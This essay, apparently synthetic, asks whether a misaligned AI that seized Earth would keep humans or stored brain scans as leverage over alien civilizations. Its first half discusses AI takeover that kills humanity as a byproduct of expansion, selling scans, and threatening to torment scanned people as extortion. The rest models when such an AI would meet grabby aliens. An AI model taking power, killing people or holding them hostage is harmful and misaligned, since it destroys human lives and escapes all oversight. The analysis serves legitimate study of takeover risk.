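# Would a Misaligned AI Keep Humans as Leverage over Alien Civilizations?

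## What does it mean to hold humans as leverage over an alien civilization?

To hold humans as leverage over an alien civilization is to keep them, in some form, in order to trade their safety for something the civilization has, or to threaten to hurt them unless it gives something up. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might get the chance to do this. Some AI safety researchers think that a capable enough misaligned AI could take effectively all power on Earth and then spread through space, gathering matter and energy for whatever it wants. Other civilizations may be spreading too, and the AI could one day meet one that cares about humans, or about the welfare of sentient beings in general.

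An AI that keeps humans "in some form" could leave people alive on Earth or in shelters, or it could keep only scans, which are stored records of brains detailed enough for a computer to run the person later. An upload is a scan that is running. A hostage is a human whose treatment depends on what a third party does, and a stored scan can be a hostage just as a living person can. The counterparty is that third party, either the civilization the AI bargains with or a faction inside it.

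The AI's territory could become very large before any bargaining starts. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay, puts the number of galaxies still reachable from Earth at about 4 billion. An AI that always has a use for more resources would send probes toward all of them, stopping only where the expansion of the universe puts the next galaxy out of reach or where another civilization's territory begins. The economist Robin Hanson and his co-authors call civilizations that expand like this "grabby". Two grabby civilizations meet when their settled regions touch, or earlier, when they first exchange signals.

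### Why an indifferent AI would need an outside reason

The AI in this scenario is indifferent to what happens to humans. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) expects that if AIs hold effectively all power, do not care about people and have no external incentive to spare them, everyone will die, "probably as a byproduct of industrial expansion". The AI builds power plants, factories, computers and probes, and uses them to build more. Eventually the growing industry boils the oceans, or takes apart the biosphere or the rest of the planet for energy and material.

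An indifferent AI would take Earth's resources even though the sun and the asteroids hold far more, because it could use all of them, so long as each yielded more than it took to extract. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, made this point in 2023. He added that sparing the Earth while using the sun would not help anyone, because the biosphere would freeze once the AI wrapped the sun in energy collectors. He also noted that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and that getting rid of them may be easier than guarding against a rival.

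So an AI would need some other reason to keep humans alive. A weak reason might be enough, since Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would take very few resources by cosmic standards. He is less hopeful about deaths from other causes. An AI might kill a great many people during the takeover to make success more likely, and a weak motive to keep humans alive probably wouldn't outweigh that.

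Greenblatt also allows that the AI might care a little about people of its own accord. A commenter under his notes objected that caring slightly needn't lead the AI to do anything for them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, not one percent of it on apples. Greenblatt answered that he means the kind of caring that would lead the AI to make small sacrifices for people. A trade with aliens mostly avoids this dispute, because the AI needn't care about people if aliens will give it something it does value in exchange for sparing them.

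### Where the idea comes from

An early version of the idea presented humans as useful helpers. proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021) describes an appeal to a future AI by Alexey Turchin, who writes on existential risk. He told the AI that human bodies would supply very few atoms, and that as it explored space it would meet other civilizations and make deals or fight wars with them. Humans, having already helped the AI master the art of war, would be useful in those wars. This argument does not depend on the aliens caring about humans.

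In 2022, Soares argued that no clever theory of rational choice would get a misaligned AI to leave humanity a share of the universe. He granted in passing that an AI that kills everyone might first scan some brains and keep the scans in case it later met an alien civilization that would buy them. Friendly buyers might then restore the people and give them a small place to live. He refused to call this humans trading with the AI, because humanity would have lost everything and would be relying on the compassion of strangers. In 2023, explaining why an indifferent AI would kill people, he included alien buyers of stored brains among the far-fetched reasons for mercy that he did not want to discuss. Critics replied that sparing people takes so few resources that their value in trade is too important to leave out.

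Greenblatt's notes brought the idea into the main discussion of why an AI might keep humans alive. He gives two sources for a small motive to do so: the AI's own preferences, and compensation from others, including "aliens the AI encounters in this universe". When pressed in the comments, he put more weight on trade of all kinds than on kindness. He also called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, which is fair, since he offers guesses here without a model to support them.

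Soares returned to the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they call the sale the most plausible story they know in which humanity keeps living. The AI's probes meet distant aliens defended by their own superintelligence, and some of those aliens want to buy a copy of the record of Earth, "for one reason or another". The aliens then run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider this a happy ending. A companion page, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, warns readers not to let such niche scenarios distract them from the much more likely outcome, in which the AI consumes the Earth and everyone dies.

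The two sides therefore agree more about the mechanism than about how much it matters. They disagree partly about what counts as death. Greenblatt does not count uploading by an AI as death if the people uploaded would be fine with it on reflection, but he does count it as death if the scans are never run. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether everyone would have died if digitized humans were kept in an alien zoo.

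*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) suggests a related argument based on reputation. An AI that expects to meet aliens might keep its creators alive and flourishing to prove that it can restrain itself around weaker beings. This would also be a hedge against meeting an alien AI that had stayed loyal to its own makers and punished AIs that destroyed theirs. This reason to spare humans also depends on aliens, but it differs from leverage because the aliens could be indifferent to humans and still want to know how the AI treats anyone in its power.

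### Meeting someone, as against predicting them

Greenblatt's list of parties that might compensate an AI for sparing humans includes both aliens it meets and others it never will. In acausal trade, agents that cannot communicate cooperate because each acts on its prediction of the other. For example, a civilization in an unreachable universe might further the AI's goals there if it predicts that the AI spares humans here. Simulation arguments rely on the AI's uncertainty about whether its world is real. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that a civilization that solved alignment run many simulated worlds on the verge of building advanced AI, and give ten real planets to any AI that takes over a simulated world and leaves its people alone. An AI that cannot tell whether it lives in such a world then has good reason to leave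 humans alone. Matolcsi traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted on an internet forum in 2007, and regards his own version as basically acausal trade. Trade with aliens the AI meets depends on neither argument. They are in the same universe and can hand over matter or territory, which gives even an AI that considers only the effects of its own actions a reason to spare humans. This matters because, according to *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors*, a purely causal reasoner is the kind of AI least likely to spare them.

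### Sale and extortion

Matolcsi insists that his offer is not a threat. An AI that refuses it still gets a server to run on, and for most goals it could have, it is better off than if nobody had made the offer. The same comparison distinguishes selling from extortion in an AI's deals with aliens. The AI is selling if aliens who refuse end up as well off as they would have been had it never dealt with them. It is extorting them if refusal leaves them worse off than that, because the AI then does harm it would otherwise have had no reason to do.

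Suppose an AI has stored scans of a billion people and meets a civilization that would value seeing them restored to good lives at 100 units. The AI offers to restore them in exchange for resources worth 10 units. If the civilization declines, the scans stay in storage. Suppose instead that the AI threatens to run the scans in torment unless it gets the same 10 units. The civilization counts that suffering as a loss of 100 units. The AI gains nothing from the torment itself and would not inflict it if there were no one to threaten.

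| What the counterparty gets | AI never deals with it | It refuses | It pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the scans | 0 | 0 | +90 |
| Threat to torment the people scanned | 0 | −100 | −10 |

The buyer in the first row has reason to be glad that the AI turned up, while the victim in the second row would rather the AI had never found it, even if it pays. Unlike the buyer, the victim also has a reason to adopt a refusal policy, a standing commitment not to give in to threats, because a civilization known to pay attracts more of them. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that an AI would actively want to harm people, but one route he sees is a threat like the one in the second row, which the AI might issue itself or carry out for another system that pays it. He expects the result to be worse than death for the humans involved.

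The wording of a demand does little to show whether it is extortion or a sale. "Pay, or I take the Earth apart" sounds like extortion, but by the baseline test it is a sale, however ugly, if the AI was going to take the Earth apart for materials anyway. The AI is offering to give up something it wants, and a counterparty that refuses ends up where it would have been if the two had never met.

Whether "Pay, or I delete the scans" is a sale or extortion is harder to decide, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the AI made the scans only because it hoped for buyers. If it had expected none, the people would have died and no record would exist. Compared with that world, deletion takes nothing away from the counterparty, so the demand is a sale with a deadline. But suppose instead that only this counterparty were absent and the AI still hoped for other buyers. Then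 it would have kept the scans for the next one. Since storing them takes very few resources, the only reason to delete them is to pressure this counterparty, which looks like extortion.

"Never dealt with it" can mean either world, so the test as stated doesn't settle the question. The counterparty would do better to ask what the AI would do if it knew for certain that it wouldn't be paid. If storage is a burden and other customers are unlikely, the AI would delete the scans anyway, and a policy of refusal would save nobody. If it would keep them, the threat exists only because it might work, and refusing makes sense. But civilizations that openly treat every such demand as extortion also give AIs elsewhere less reason to scan anyone in the first place.

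### What has to be true

For leverage to give an AI a reason to keep humans, five conditions have to hold together:

1. **An encounter occurs.** Some other civilization must exist within reach, and the AI must meet it, or at least exchange signals with it, while it still has humans to offer.

2. **The counterparty cares.** It must want humans safe, or want them for something. The kind of caring limits the kind of deal. The zookeepers whom Yudkowsky and Soares imagine might pay well for a copy, but if they have no interest in how the copy feels, a threat of torment gets the AI nowhere.

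3. **Humans are the right thing to have kept.** A commenter under Greenblatt's notes pointed out that some buyers might pay extra for a civilization that had gone on living, while others would prefer an untouched copy to one that had spent millions of years in poor conditions. The AI has to guess, and the choice between living people and scans is part of the guess.

4. **The bargain succeeds.** The parties have to agree on a price and trust each other enough to exchange. The author of *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* concedes that outsiders may find it very hard to check how distant humans are really doing, and that faking their happiness could be cheaper than providing it. Delivery is a problem as well. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes that humanity radio out advice never to run or build anything from messages sent by Earth, and a scan that arrives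 by radio is exactly that sort of message.

5. **The gain exceeds the cost.** The AI bears the expense and delay of keeping humans, and any danger they pose, from the beginning. Payment comes much later if it comes at all.

The first four feed into the fifth. In the simplest case, with one possible encounter and one possible deal, an AI that wants only to maximize its expected resources keeps humans if

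p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × G > C

where G is what the deal would bring in, C is the cost of keeping the humans, and the four p's are the probabilities of the first four conditions, each taken on the assumption that the ones before it hold. A small product can still be enough if C is small compared with G. If any one factor is close to zero, only an enormous G or a negligible C rescues the case.

The AI has to make these estimates itself, and early, because by the time it could survey its surroundings properly, the industrial expansion may already have killed everyone it failed to set aside. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* concludes that the argument works even if aliens don't exist, so long as the AI could not rule them out. An AI might therefore keep humans to trade and never meet any aliens, or wrongly decide that there are none and have no humans left to offer when it meets some.

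## When would an AI spreading from Earth meet other civilizations?

An AI could use humans as leverage only once it met another civilization, and the first meeting is probably a long way off. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate that a civilization expanding from Earth could meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Nobody has detected another civilization, so the estimate comes from a model fitted to the timing of evolution on Earth, today's date and the fact that the sky looks empty.

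The model works the same way whether the expanding civilization is biological or an AI. S. Jay Olson, a physicist who built earlier models of this kind, lists an AI accident as one way expansion could start. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), he imagines a self-improving AI with a primitive goal that "finds no reason to stop at the boundaries of its home world".

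### The Hanson model

Each grabby civilization in this model appears at some place and time and then expands at a fixed speed, which is the same for all of them. It visibly changes the space it takes and prevents other grabby civilizations from arising there. The chance that one has appeared in a given small region by time t after the Big Bang, if no other got there first, is

(t/k)ⁿ

where n is the power and k is the rate constant. The speed, s, is the third parameter.

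The power comes from the idea of hard steps, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Life has to pass through several transitions in order, and each hard one would on average take far longer than a planet stays habitable. Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022) lists the six that Carter counted: the origin of life, bacteria, complex cells, sex, many-celled animals and intelligence. With one hard step, doubling the available time would double the chance of success. With two, both have to happen within that time, so doubling it multiplies the chance by four. With six, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. The same mathematics applies to cancer, because a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

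Hanson and colleagues estimate n from gaps in Earth's history. On the rare planets where every hard step finishes in time, the gaps before each step and after the last one are about equal on average, even if some steps are much harder than others. Earth's habitable window is about 5.4 billion years, so e hard steps should leave gaps of about 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which gives e = 12.5. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which gives e = 3.9. Hanson and colleagues take n = 6 as a conservative middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible. The evidence is thin, because it comes from two gaps on one planet and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of three.

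Hanson and colleagues derive the rate constant from today's date, which is surprisingly early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and some stars will shine for trillions of years. If the chance of advanced life rises as a high power n of time, nearly all of it should appear on long-lived planets in the distant future. They calculate that more than 99 percent would appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, which sets a deadline for any others to appear in empty space.

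Given that deadline, humanity may have arrived at quite an ordinary time. Earth could produce a grabby civilization within ten million years, which is very short on this scale, so Hanson and colleagues treat today as a random draw from the dates when such civilizations begin. They assume humanity is equally likely to be at any percentile in the order of arrival, and use this to set k. The method works even if humans never expand, just as someone on a strange planet who can tell that they could jump 1.3 metres has learned something about its gravity without jumping. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* points out that this step relies on one disputed theory of how to reason from one's own existence. Other theories change the odds that alien civilizations exist.

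Hanson and colleagues infer how fast civilizations expand from the fact that we see none. Slowly expanding civilizations would be visible for a very long time before they arrived, as patches of sky much larger than the full moon. Light from a fast one would arrive only shortly before the civilization itself. If a civilization spreading at close to light speed were near enough and old enough for us to see, it would usually have reached Earth already, and humans would never have evolved. Seeing none is therefore evidence against slow expansion. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit that evidence badly, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations spread at more than half the speed of light.

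That inference assumes that expansion is conspicuous. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that civilizations could expand without becoming so visible. Hanson and colleagues accept that if expansion causes changes too subtle for astronomers to have noticed yet, current data put no limit on its speed.

### What the simulation gives

The program scatters 100 million candidate origins at random through a box of space and gives each a date drawn from the power law, which makes later dates more likely. It then goes through the candidates in order of date and deletes any whose position an earlier civilization's frontier would already have reached. The others start to expand.

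Suppose frontiers move at half light speed and one civilization begins 10 billion years after the Big Bang. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its frontier reaches a point one billion light-years away at 12 billion years, so the program deletes a candidate due to appear there at 13 billion. A candidate due there at 11 billion survives, and the two civilizations meet half a billion years later. The survivors keep growing until they fill the box. The program accounts for the expansion of the universe by measuring distance in coordinates that stretch with it, so galaxies keep their positions.

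Speed has surprisingly little effect on the wait. If every frontier moved twice as fast, the origins would have to be twice as far apart to produce the same pattern of dates, and the meetings would happen when they did before. The power matters more, because a high power bunches the origins together in time, and neighbours then meet sooner. Hanson and colleagues give figures for two scenarios:

| Wait until the first meeting | n = 6, half light speed | n = 12, three-quarters light speed |
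|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| Lower quartile | 490 million years | 190 million years |
| Upper quartile | 2.2 billion years | 880 million years |

The headline range of 200 million to 2 billion years roughly covers the middle of both distributions, but in the slower scenario a quarter of civilizations wait more than 2.2 billion years. In the table's half-light-speed column, at least three-quarters of civilizations can already see a neighbour when they begin. Humans see none, so an AI from Earth should probably expect a longer wait than that column suggests. The estimates of the longest waits are the least reliable, because they apply when humanity is among the first civilizations to arrive, where the power law is the worst approximation.

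Hanson got a similar answer earlier from a much cruder simulation, a spreadsheet with 1,000 candidates along a single line. His Overcoming Bias post *How Far To Grabby Aliens?* gives a median wait of about 1 billion years and a one in ten chance of a meeting within about 250 million years. The agreement is some evidence that the calculations are right, but it doesn't support the assumptions, which are nearly the same in both simulations.

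Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations now control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. The share already taken when a civilization begins varies a lot with its order of arrival. In the slower scenario, that share ranges from 17 to 68 percent for the middle half of civilizations.

They expect each civilization to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Durham University's *Scientists' model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) gives one civilization per million galaxies. At the paper's density of 70 million galaxies per cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light-years), that would put neighbours about 800 million light-years apart. The full range of 100,000 to 30 million galaxies gives distances of about 370 million to 2.5 billion light-years. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, also puts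 such civilizations on the order of a billion light-years away.

Neighbours on this scale would take most of the galaxies the AI might otherwise have owned. Even 30 million galaxies is less than 1 percent of the roughly 4 billion still reachable from Earth.

### Two origins a billion light-years apart

A simple case makes these numbers easier to follow. Suppose the AI and its nearest neighbour start one billion light-years apart, both set out now at half the speed of light, and the universe isn't expanding. They meet after a billion years, half a billion light-years from Earth. If D is the distance between the origins and v is the speed of both frontiers as a fraction of light speed, the wait is D/(2v):

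| Speed of both frontiers | 400 million light-years apart | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 400 million years | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 80% | 250 million years | 630 million | 1.6 billion |
| 99% | 200 million years | 510 million | 1.3 billion |

Faster expansion shortens the wait in this table because each column holds the spacing between civilizations fixed. In the Hanson model, faster expansion implies wider spacing, so a higher speed means moving both down and to the right in the table.

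The expansion of the universe, at today's rate, lengthens the billion-year wait by about 36 million years and the 2.5-billion-year wait by about 200 million.

Starting times matter much more. If the neighbour began h billion years before the AI, and D is in billions of light-years, the wait in billions of years falls to (D/v − h)/2. If the origins are a billion light-years apart and both civilizations expand at half the speed of light, a head start of 500 million years brings the meeting forward to 750 million years from now. We see no sign of the neighbour, so it cannot have begun more than a billion years ago, or its light would have reached Earth by now. The AI therefore has at least 500 million years before they meet. At 99 percent of light speed, the minimum wait is only 5 million years, because the neighbour's frontier follows close behind its light.

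The two sides would detect each other before their frontiers meet. In the example with equal starts and half light speed, light from the neighbour's home reaches the AI's frontier after about 670 million years, when the frontiers are 330 million light-years apart. If the AI sends a greeting at once, the neighbour receives it at about 890 million years, and the reply arrives at about 960 million. They could therefore exchange only a message or two before contact, though messages could cross the border quickly after that. At 99 percent of light speed, the AI would see its neighbour only about 2.5 million years before they meet.

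The bargaining would then take place half a billion light-years from Earth. If the only humans were still on Earth, a buyer who asked to see them would wait a billion years for the reply. The AI would do better to already have some humans, or at least a record of them, at the frontier. It would also have waited a billion years for its first payment, which could make the deal nearly worthless to an AI that discounts the future at all.

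### Olson's formula

Olson adapted the mathematics of phase transitions, in which bubbles of a new phase appear at random and grow until they fill everything. In his 2014 model with a single type of civilization, the fraction of space still unoccupied at time t is

g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′)

where the integral runs from the Big Bang to t. Here f(t′) is the rate at which expanding civilizations appear per unit of volume at time t′, and V(t′, t) is the volume that one of them fills by time t. That volume is a sphere whose radius is speed multiplied by elapsed time, adjusted for cosmic expansion.

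The formula comes from counting the civilizations that would have reached a given point in space by time t. A civilization that began at t′ has reached the point by then only if it began inside a sphere of volume V(t′, t) centered on that point. Adding up the expected number of such civilizations over all earlier starting times gives the average number that would have arrived. If civilizations appear independently and at random, the chance that none has arrived is e to the power of minus that average. An average of one leaves 37 percent of space empty, and an average of three leaves 5 percent.

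Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, simplifies this for the present day to

g = exp(−1268 α v³)

where α is the peak rate of appearance, counted per cubic billion light-years per billion years. Because v enters as a cube, halving the speed cuts the exponent by a factor of eight.

Olson and Hanson differ mainly over when civilizations appear. Olson derives the rate at which they appear from the history of star and planet formation. In the 2014 version, intelligence can appear on an Earth-like planet only when the planet is between 4.5 and 6 billion years old. One of the simplified rate curves in the 2018 paper starts 7 billion years after the Big Bang, peaks at 11 billion and falls to zero at 26 billion. Hanson's rate follows a power law and keeps rising until other civilizations take the space.

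This difference changes the spacing between civilizations a good deal. Under a steep power law, civilizations originate within a short period, and it takes many of them to fill half the universe quickly. Olson's curve allows earlier civilizations billions of years to expand, so fewer are enough. With his curve and frontiers moving at 80 percent of light speed, civilizations in a universe that is 63 percent full are more than 5 billion light-years apart, about twice the top of Hanson's range. The wait to meet one doesn't double, because an older neighbour has already covered much of the distance.

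Hanson also uses today's date to estimate how common grabby civilizations are, while Olson uses it only to set a ceiling on α. If α were very high, humans would have arrived implausibly late, just before the last empty space disappeared. Olson's suggested ceiling is the rate at which 63 percent of space would be occupied by now, which would put humanity among the last 7 to 10 percent of civilizations to find themselves in an empty-looking galaxy. Below the ceiling, he regards α as uncertain over many orders of magnitude. At a tenth of the ceiling rate, about 10 percent of space would be occupied. At a thousandth, only 0.1 percent would be, and an AI would expand for a very long time before meeting another civilization.

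Olson's looser treatment is safer with a sample of one, but it also gives an AI much less to plan with.

Olson's version makes the argument about speed precise. At his ceiling, the expected number of expanding civilizations visible from Earth is 1/v³ − 1, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. That comes to seven at half light speed, about one at 80 percent and 0.03 at 99 percent. If the universe is more than half full and expansion is easy to see, frontiers probably move much faster than half light speed. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion* (2015) notes some limits of this kind of modelling, which treats matter as evenly spread, averages the rate at which civilizations appear over the whole universe and assumes that they behave uniformly.

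### What limits the speed of settlement

Stopping is harder than starting. A probe can get its launch speed from a fixed launcher at home, but it has to slow down at its destination, and if it uses rockets it has to carry the fuel all the way. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, work out how much. They assume a replicator of 30 grams, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself and much else. The mass at launch is

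m₀ = m₁ × exp(artanh(v) / u)

where m₁ is the 30 grams that arrive, v is the speed to shed and u is the effective exhaust speed, both as fractions of light speed. They put u at 0.567 for antimatter, 0.084 for fusion and 0.040 for fission.

| Speed to shed | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 0.08 kg | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80% | 0.2 kg | 14 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
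| 99% | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | more than the mass of Jupiter |

Armstrong and Sandberg put the top speed of a rocket at 50 percent of light speed for fission, 80 percent for fusion and 99 percent for antimatter. A grain of dust between galaxies can destroy a fast probe, so their plan includes duplicates to allow for losses. Even so, they calculate that about six hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to launch probes toward every reachable galaxy.

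The fuel estimates depend heavily on the tiny payload. Armstrong and Sandberg give 500 tonnes as a conservative upper limit for a replicator, based on a detailed 1980 design. That is about 17 million times heavier than the tiny payload, and the fuel grows in proportion, so a fusion probe at 80 percent of light speed would weigh over 200 million tonnes. But they leave out ways of braking without rockets, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field. Speeds above half that of light look physically possible, but nobody has built any of these machines, so the exact figure is a guess.

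A frontier can also move more slowly than its probes. In Hanson and colleagues' model, a civilization stops, develops local resources and sets out again. If each hop covers 10 million light-years at 80 percent of light speed and each stop lasts a million years, the frontier advances at 74 percent of light speed. Stops slow the frontier more when they are longer or the hops are shorter. In Olson's model, the leading probes gather material and reproduce as they travel, leaving others behind to settle, which avoids most of this delay.

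Olson expects mature civilizations to spread at nearly the same speed, since they all face the same physics and going faster gets much harder near the practical limit, whatever that is. An AI that spread more slowly would lose territory. If it spread at half the speed of light toward a neighbour a billion light-years away that was spreading at 80 percent of light speed, they would meet after 770 million years, only 385 million light-years from Earth. If both regions were spheres, the AI's would have about a quarter of the neighbour's volume.

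### How many neighbours there would be

Before reaching its first border, the AI might meet quiet civilizations, which never expand far. They are probably rare at any given moment. Hanson and colleagues calculate that quiet civilizations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than ten million to one for us to expect even one active in our galaxy now, assuming that each lasts a million years. Their model counts the Milky Way as about 1,000 average galaxies, so in a territory of a million average galaxies, a ratio of about ten thousand to one would be enough to expect one active at a time. But a civilization confined to a few planets would have little to offer in trade, and the AI could probably take whatever it had.

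Grabby neighbours would have resources to trade. The Hanson model doesn't specify whether civilizations that meet fight or keep a peaceful border, but geometry mostly determines how many direct neighbours each one has. A ball packed among equal balls touches at most twelve others. Real territories would differ in size and shape, so a dozen or so is only a rough guess. The neighbours wouldn't all meet the AI at once. In the example above, a neighbour twice as far away would arrive a billion years after the first, unless another civilization got in between.

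Beyond the direct neighbours, contact would have to pass through other civilizations' space. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Robin Hanson predicted that each grabby civilization would hear about and even meet "thousands of others". He didn't derive the number there, but it is about the right size. Dividing 4 billion reachable galaxies by a million per civilization gives 4,000, and the full range in his paper gives about 130 to 40,000. Hanson expects this contact to continue for about 100 billion years. By roughly 150 billion years, cosmic expansion will have separated the clusters of galaxies from one another, and an AI that still had humans to trade could offer them only to civilizations in its own cluster.

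## How likely is it that it meets no one?

The waiting times in the Hanson and Olson models apply only if there is another civilization to meet. Estimates of the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe range from less than 0.1 percent to about 95 percent. Most of that range comes from a disagreement about what we can infer from our own existence, and telescope observations will not resolve it.

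### The case for an empty universe

The usual starting point is the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate how many civilizations in our galaxy we could detect today. The factors include the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets where life appears, and how long a detectable civilization lasts. People normally use one best guess for each factor, and if those guesses are optimistic, the galaxy should be full of civilizations. We see none, and this mismatch is called the Fermi paradox.

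Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using a single guess for each factor. Their toy example multiplies nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2, to get the chance of a civilization at any one star. If all nine are set to the midpoint, 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, 21 percent of galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 because a few draws with very high products pull it up, but half of all draws give fewer than about nine.

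The real factors are much more uncertain than this, particularly the rate at which life starts. Nobody knows, even to within 20 orders of magnitude, how much suitable chemistry a young planet has, or how improbable the chemical step to life was. Sandberg and colleagues therefore modelled the number of times life would start on a suitable planet as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They also tried a method that depends less on their own judgment, drawing each factor at random from other people's published guesses.

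| Chance that we are alone | In the galaxy | In the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| The same, given no signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| The same, given no galaxy-wide civilization in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| The same, given that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

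The bottom row matters most here because it covers civilizations that spread, which are the ones an AI would need to know about. It is also the least reliable row, because the Drake equation assumes a steady state and doesn't easily account for settlement.

The result holds under large changes to most of the inputs. With every other factor at the most optimistic published value, Sandberg and colleagues still get a 32 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before accounting for the fact that we have seen no aliens. But the range of 50 orders of magnitude for how easily life begins is a judgment rather than a measurement. Someone who expects chemists to find an easy route to life would use a much narrower range, which would make an empty universe much less likely.

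The Drake equation also counts only civilizations alive at one time, while new ones could appear over the billions of years available to the AI. If civilizations last a million years, a universe with one alive at any moment produces 10,000 of them in 10 billion years. This raises the chance of meeting one only a little, because it adds four orders of magnitude to the count, while the lowest estimates fall short by dozens.

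### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

Sandberg and colleagues don't treat our existence as evidence that life is common. Some philosophers think we should, but they disagree about how. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as everyone in a civilization that has not yet expanded. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed. SSA therefore favours hypotheses on which a large share of observers are in our position, while SIA favours hypotheses on which a large number are.

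Suppose that "our position" means being a young civilization in empty space at around today's date, and consider three possible universes:

| Universe | Civilizations in our position | Civilizations ever |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 10 | 10 |
| Crowded, with most arriving later | 100 | 10,000 |
| Crowded, with expansion soon shutting out later arrivals | 100 | 100 |

If the sparse universe and the crowded one with late arrivals start at even odds, SIA makes the crowded universe 91 percent likely, because it weighs 10 civilizations against 100. SSA weighs a share of 100 percent against a share of 1 percent, so it makes the crowded universe only 1 percent likely. If expansion instead shuts out later arrivals in the crowded universe, SIA still gives 91 percent, but the two shares are equal, so SSA leaves the odds even.

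Hanson's deadline more or less stops our early arrival from counting as evidence against a crowded universe, but our arrival date isn't evidence against a sparse universe either if civilizations there tend to arrive at about the same time anyway.

Both rules have awkward consequences. Under SSA, the answer depends on who belongs in the reference class, and nobody has a good way to decide that. The standard objection to SIA is the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, in which SIA makes a philosopher so sure that observers are plentiful that he keeps betting on it despite mounting experimental evidence against it.

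### What each rule predicts

Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, applies SIA to his own model. He begins by giving equal weight to every order of magnitude of α, the peak rate at which expanding civilizations appear. He then multiplies the weight of each rate by the rate itself, because more expanding civilizations imply more young ones like ours, and by the fraction of space still empty today, because we could not have appeared in occupied space. The result is

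P(α) = 1268 v³ × exp(−1268 α v³)

where v is again the expansion speed. The average of this distribution is the rate at which 63 percent of space would be full by now, which Olson had earlier suggested only as a ceiling.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the chance that at least one expanding civilization is visible from Earth is 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The chance is 88 percent for v = 0.5, 49 percent for v = 0.8 and 3 percent for v = 0.99. An empty sky could therefore be evidence against SIA instead of against slow expansion, but nobody has yet searched the whole sky to the necessary depth.

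Even a complete search that found nothing would do little for the case that the AI will meet no one. After such a search, the share of the universe that expanding life never reaches would be, on average,

1268 / (1268 + 207,986 v³)

which is 5 percent at half light speed and 1 percent at 80 percent. The AI's chance of meeting no one would be lower still, because it would be spreading over an enormous region and would meet anyone who came near. The 207,986 depends on Olson's guess about how many civilizations will appear in the distant future, so it is less reliable than the rest.

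Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, gets a similar answer from a different starting point. He takes the Sandberg distribution for the origin of life, makes it more pessimistic, discards the cases where another civilization would already have reached our galaxy, and applies SIA. In his simulation of expansion at 80 percent of light speed, a civilization leaving Earth now finds, on average, that 95 percent of the space it could reach is already taken by the time it arrives. It reaches the other 5 percent first, but other civilizations would eventually have reached about two-thirds of that. At his median estimate of how common civilizations are, Earth's share is 0.5 percent, or about 20 million of the 4 billion reachable galaxies. That falls within Hanson's range.

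Finnveden also argues that rejecting SIA may make no difference to what an agent should do. If an agent has many copies that all reason alike, each one in effect chooses for all of them, so its choices matter more in universes with more copies. An AI that reasons this way, and that values resources wherever any of its copies gets them, would act as if neighbours were common even if it thought they probably weren't. An AI that cares only about its own region doesn't have this reason to act as if neighbours were common.

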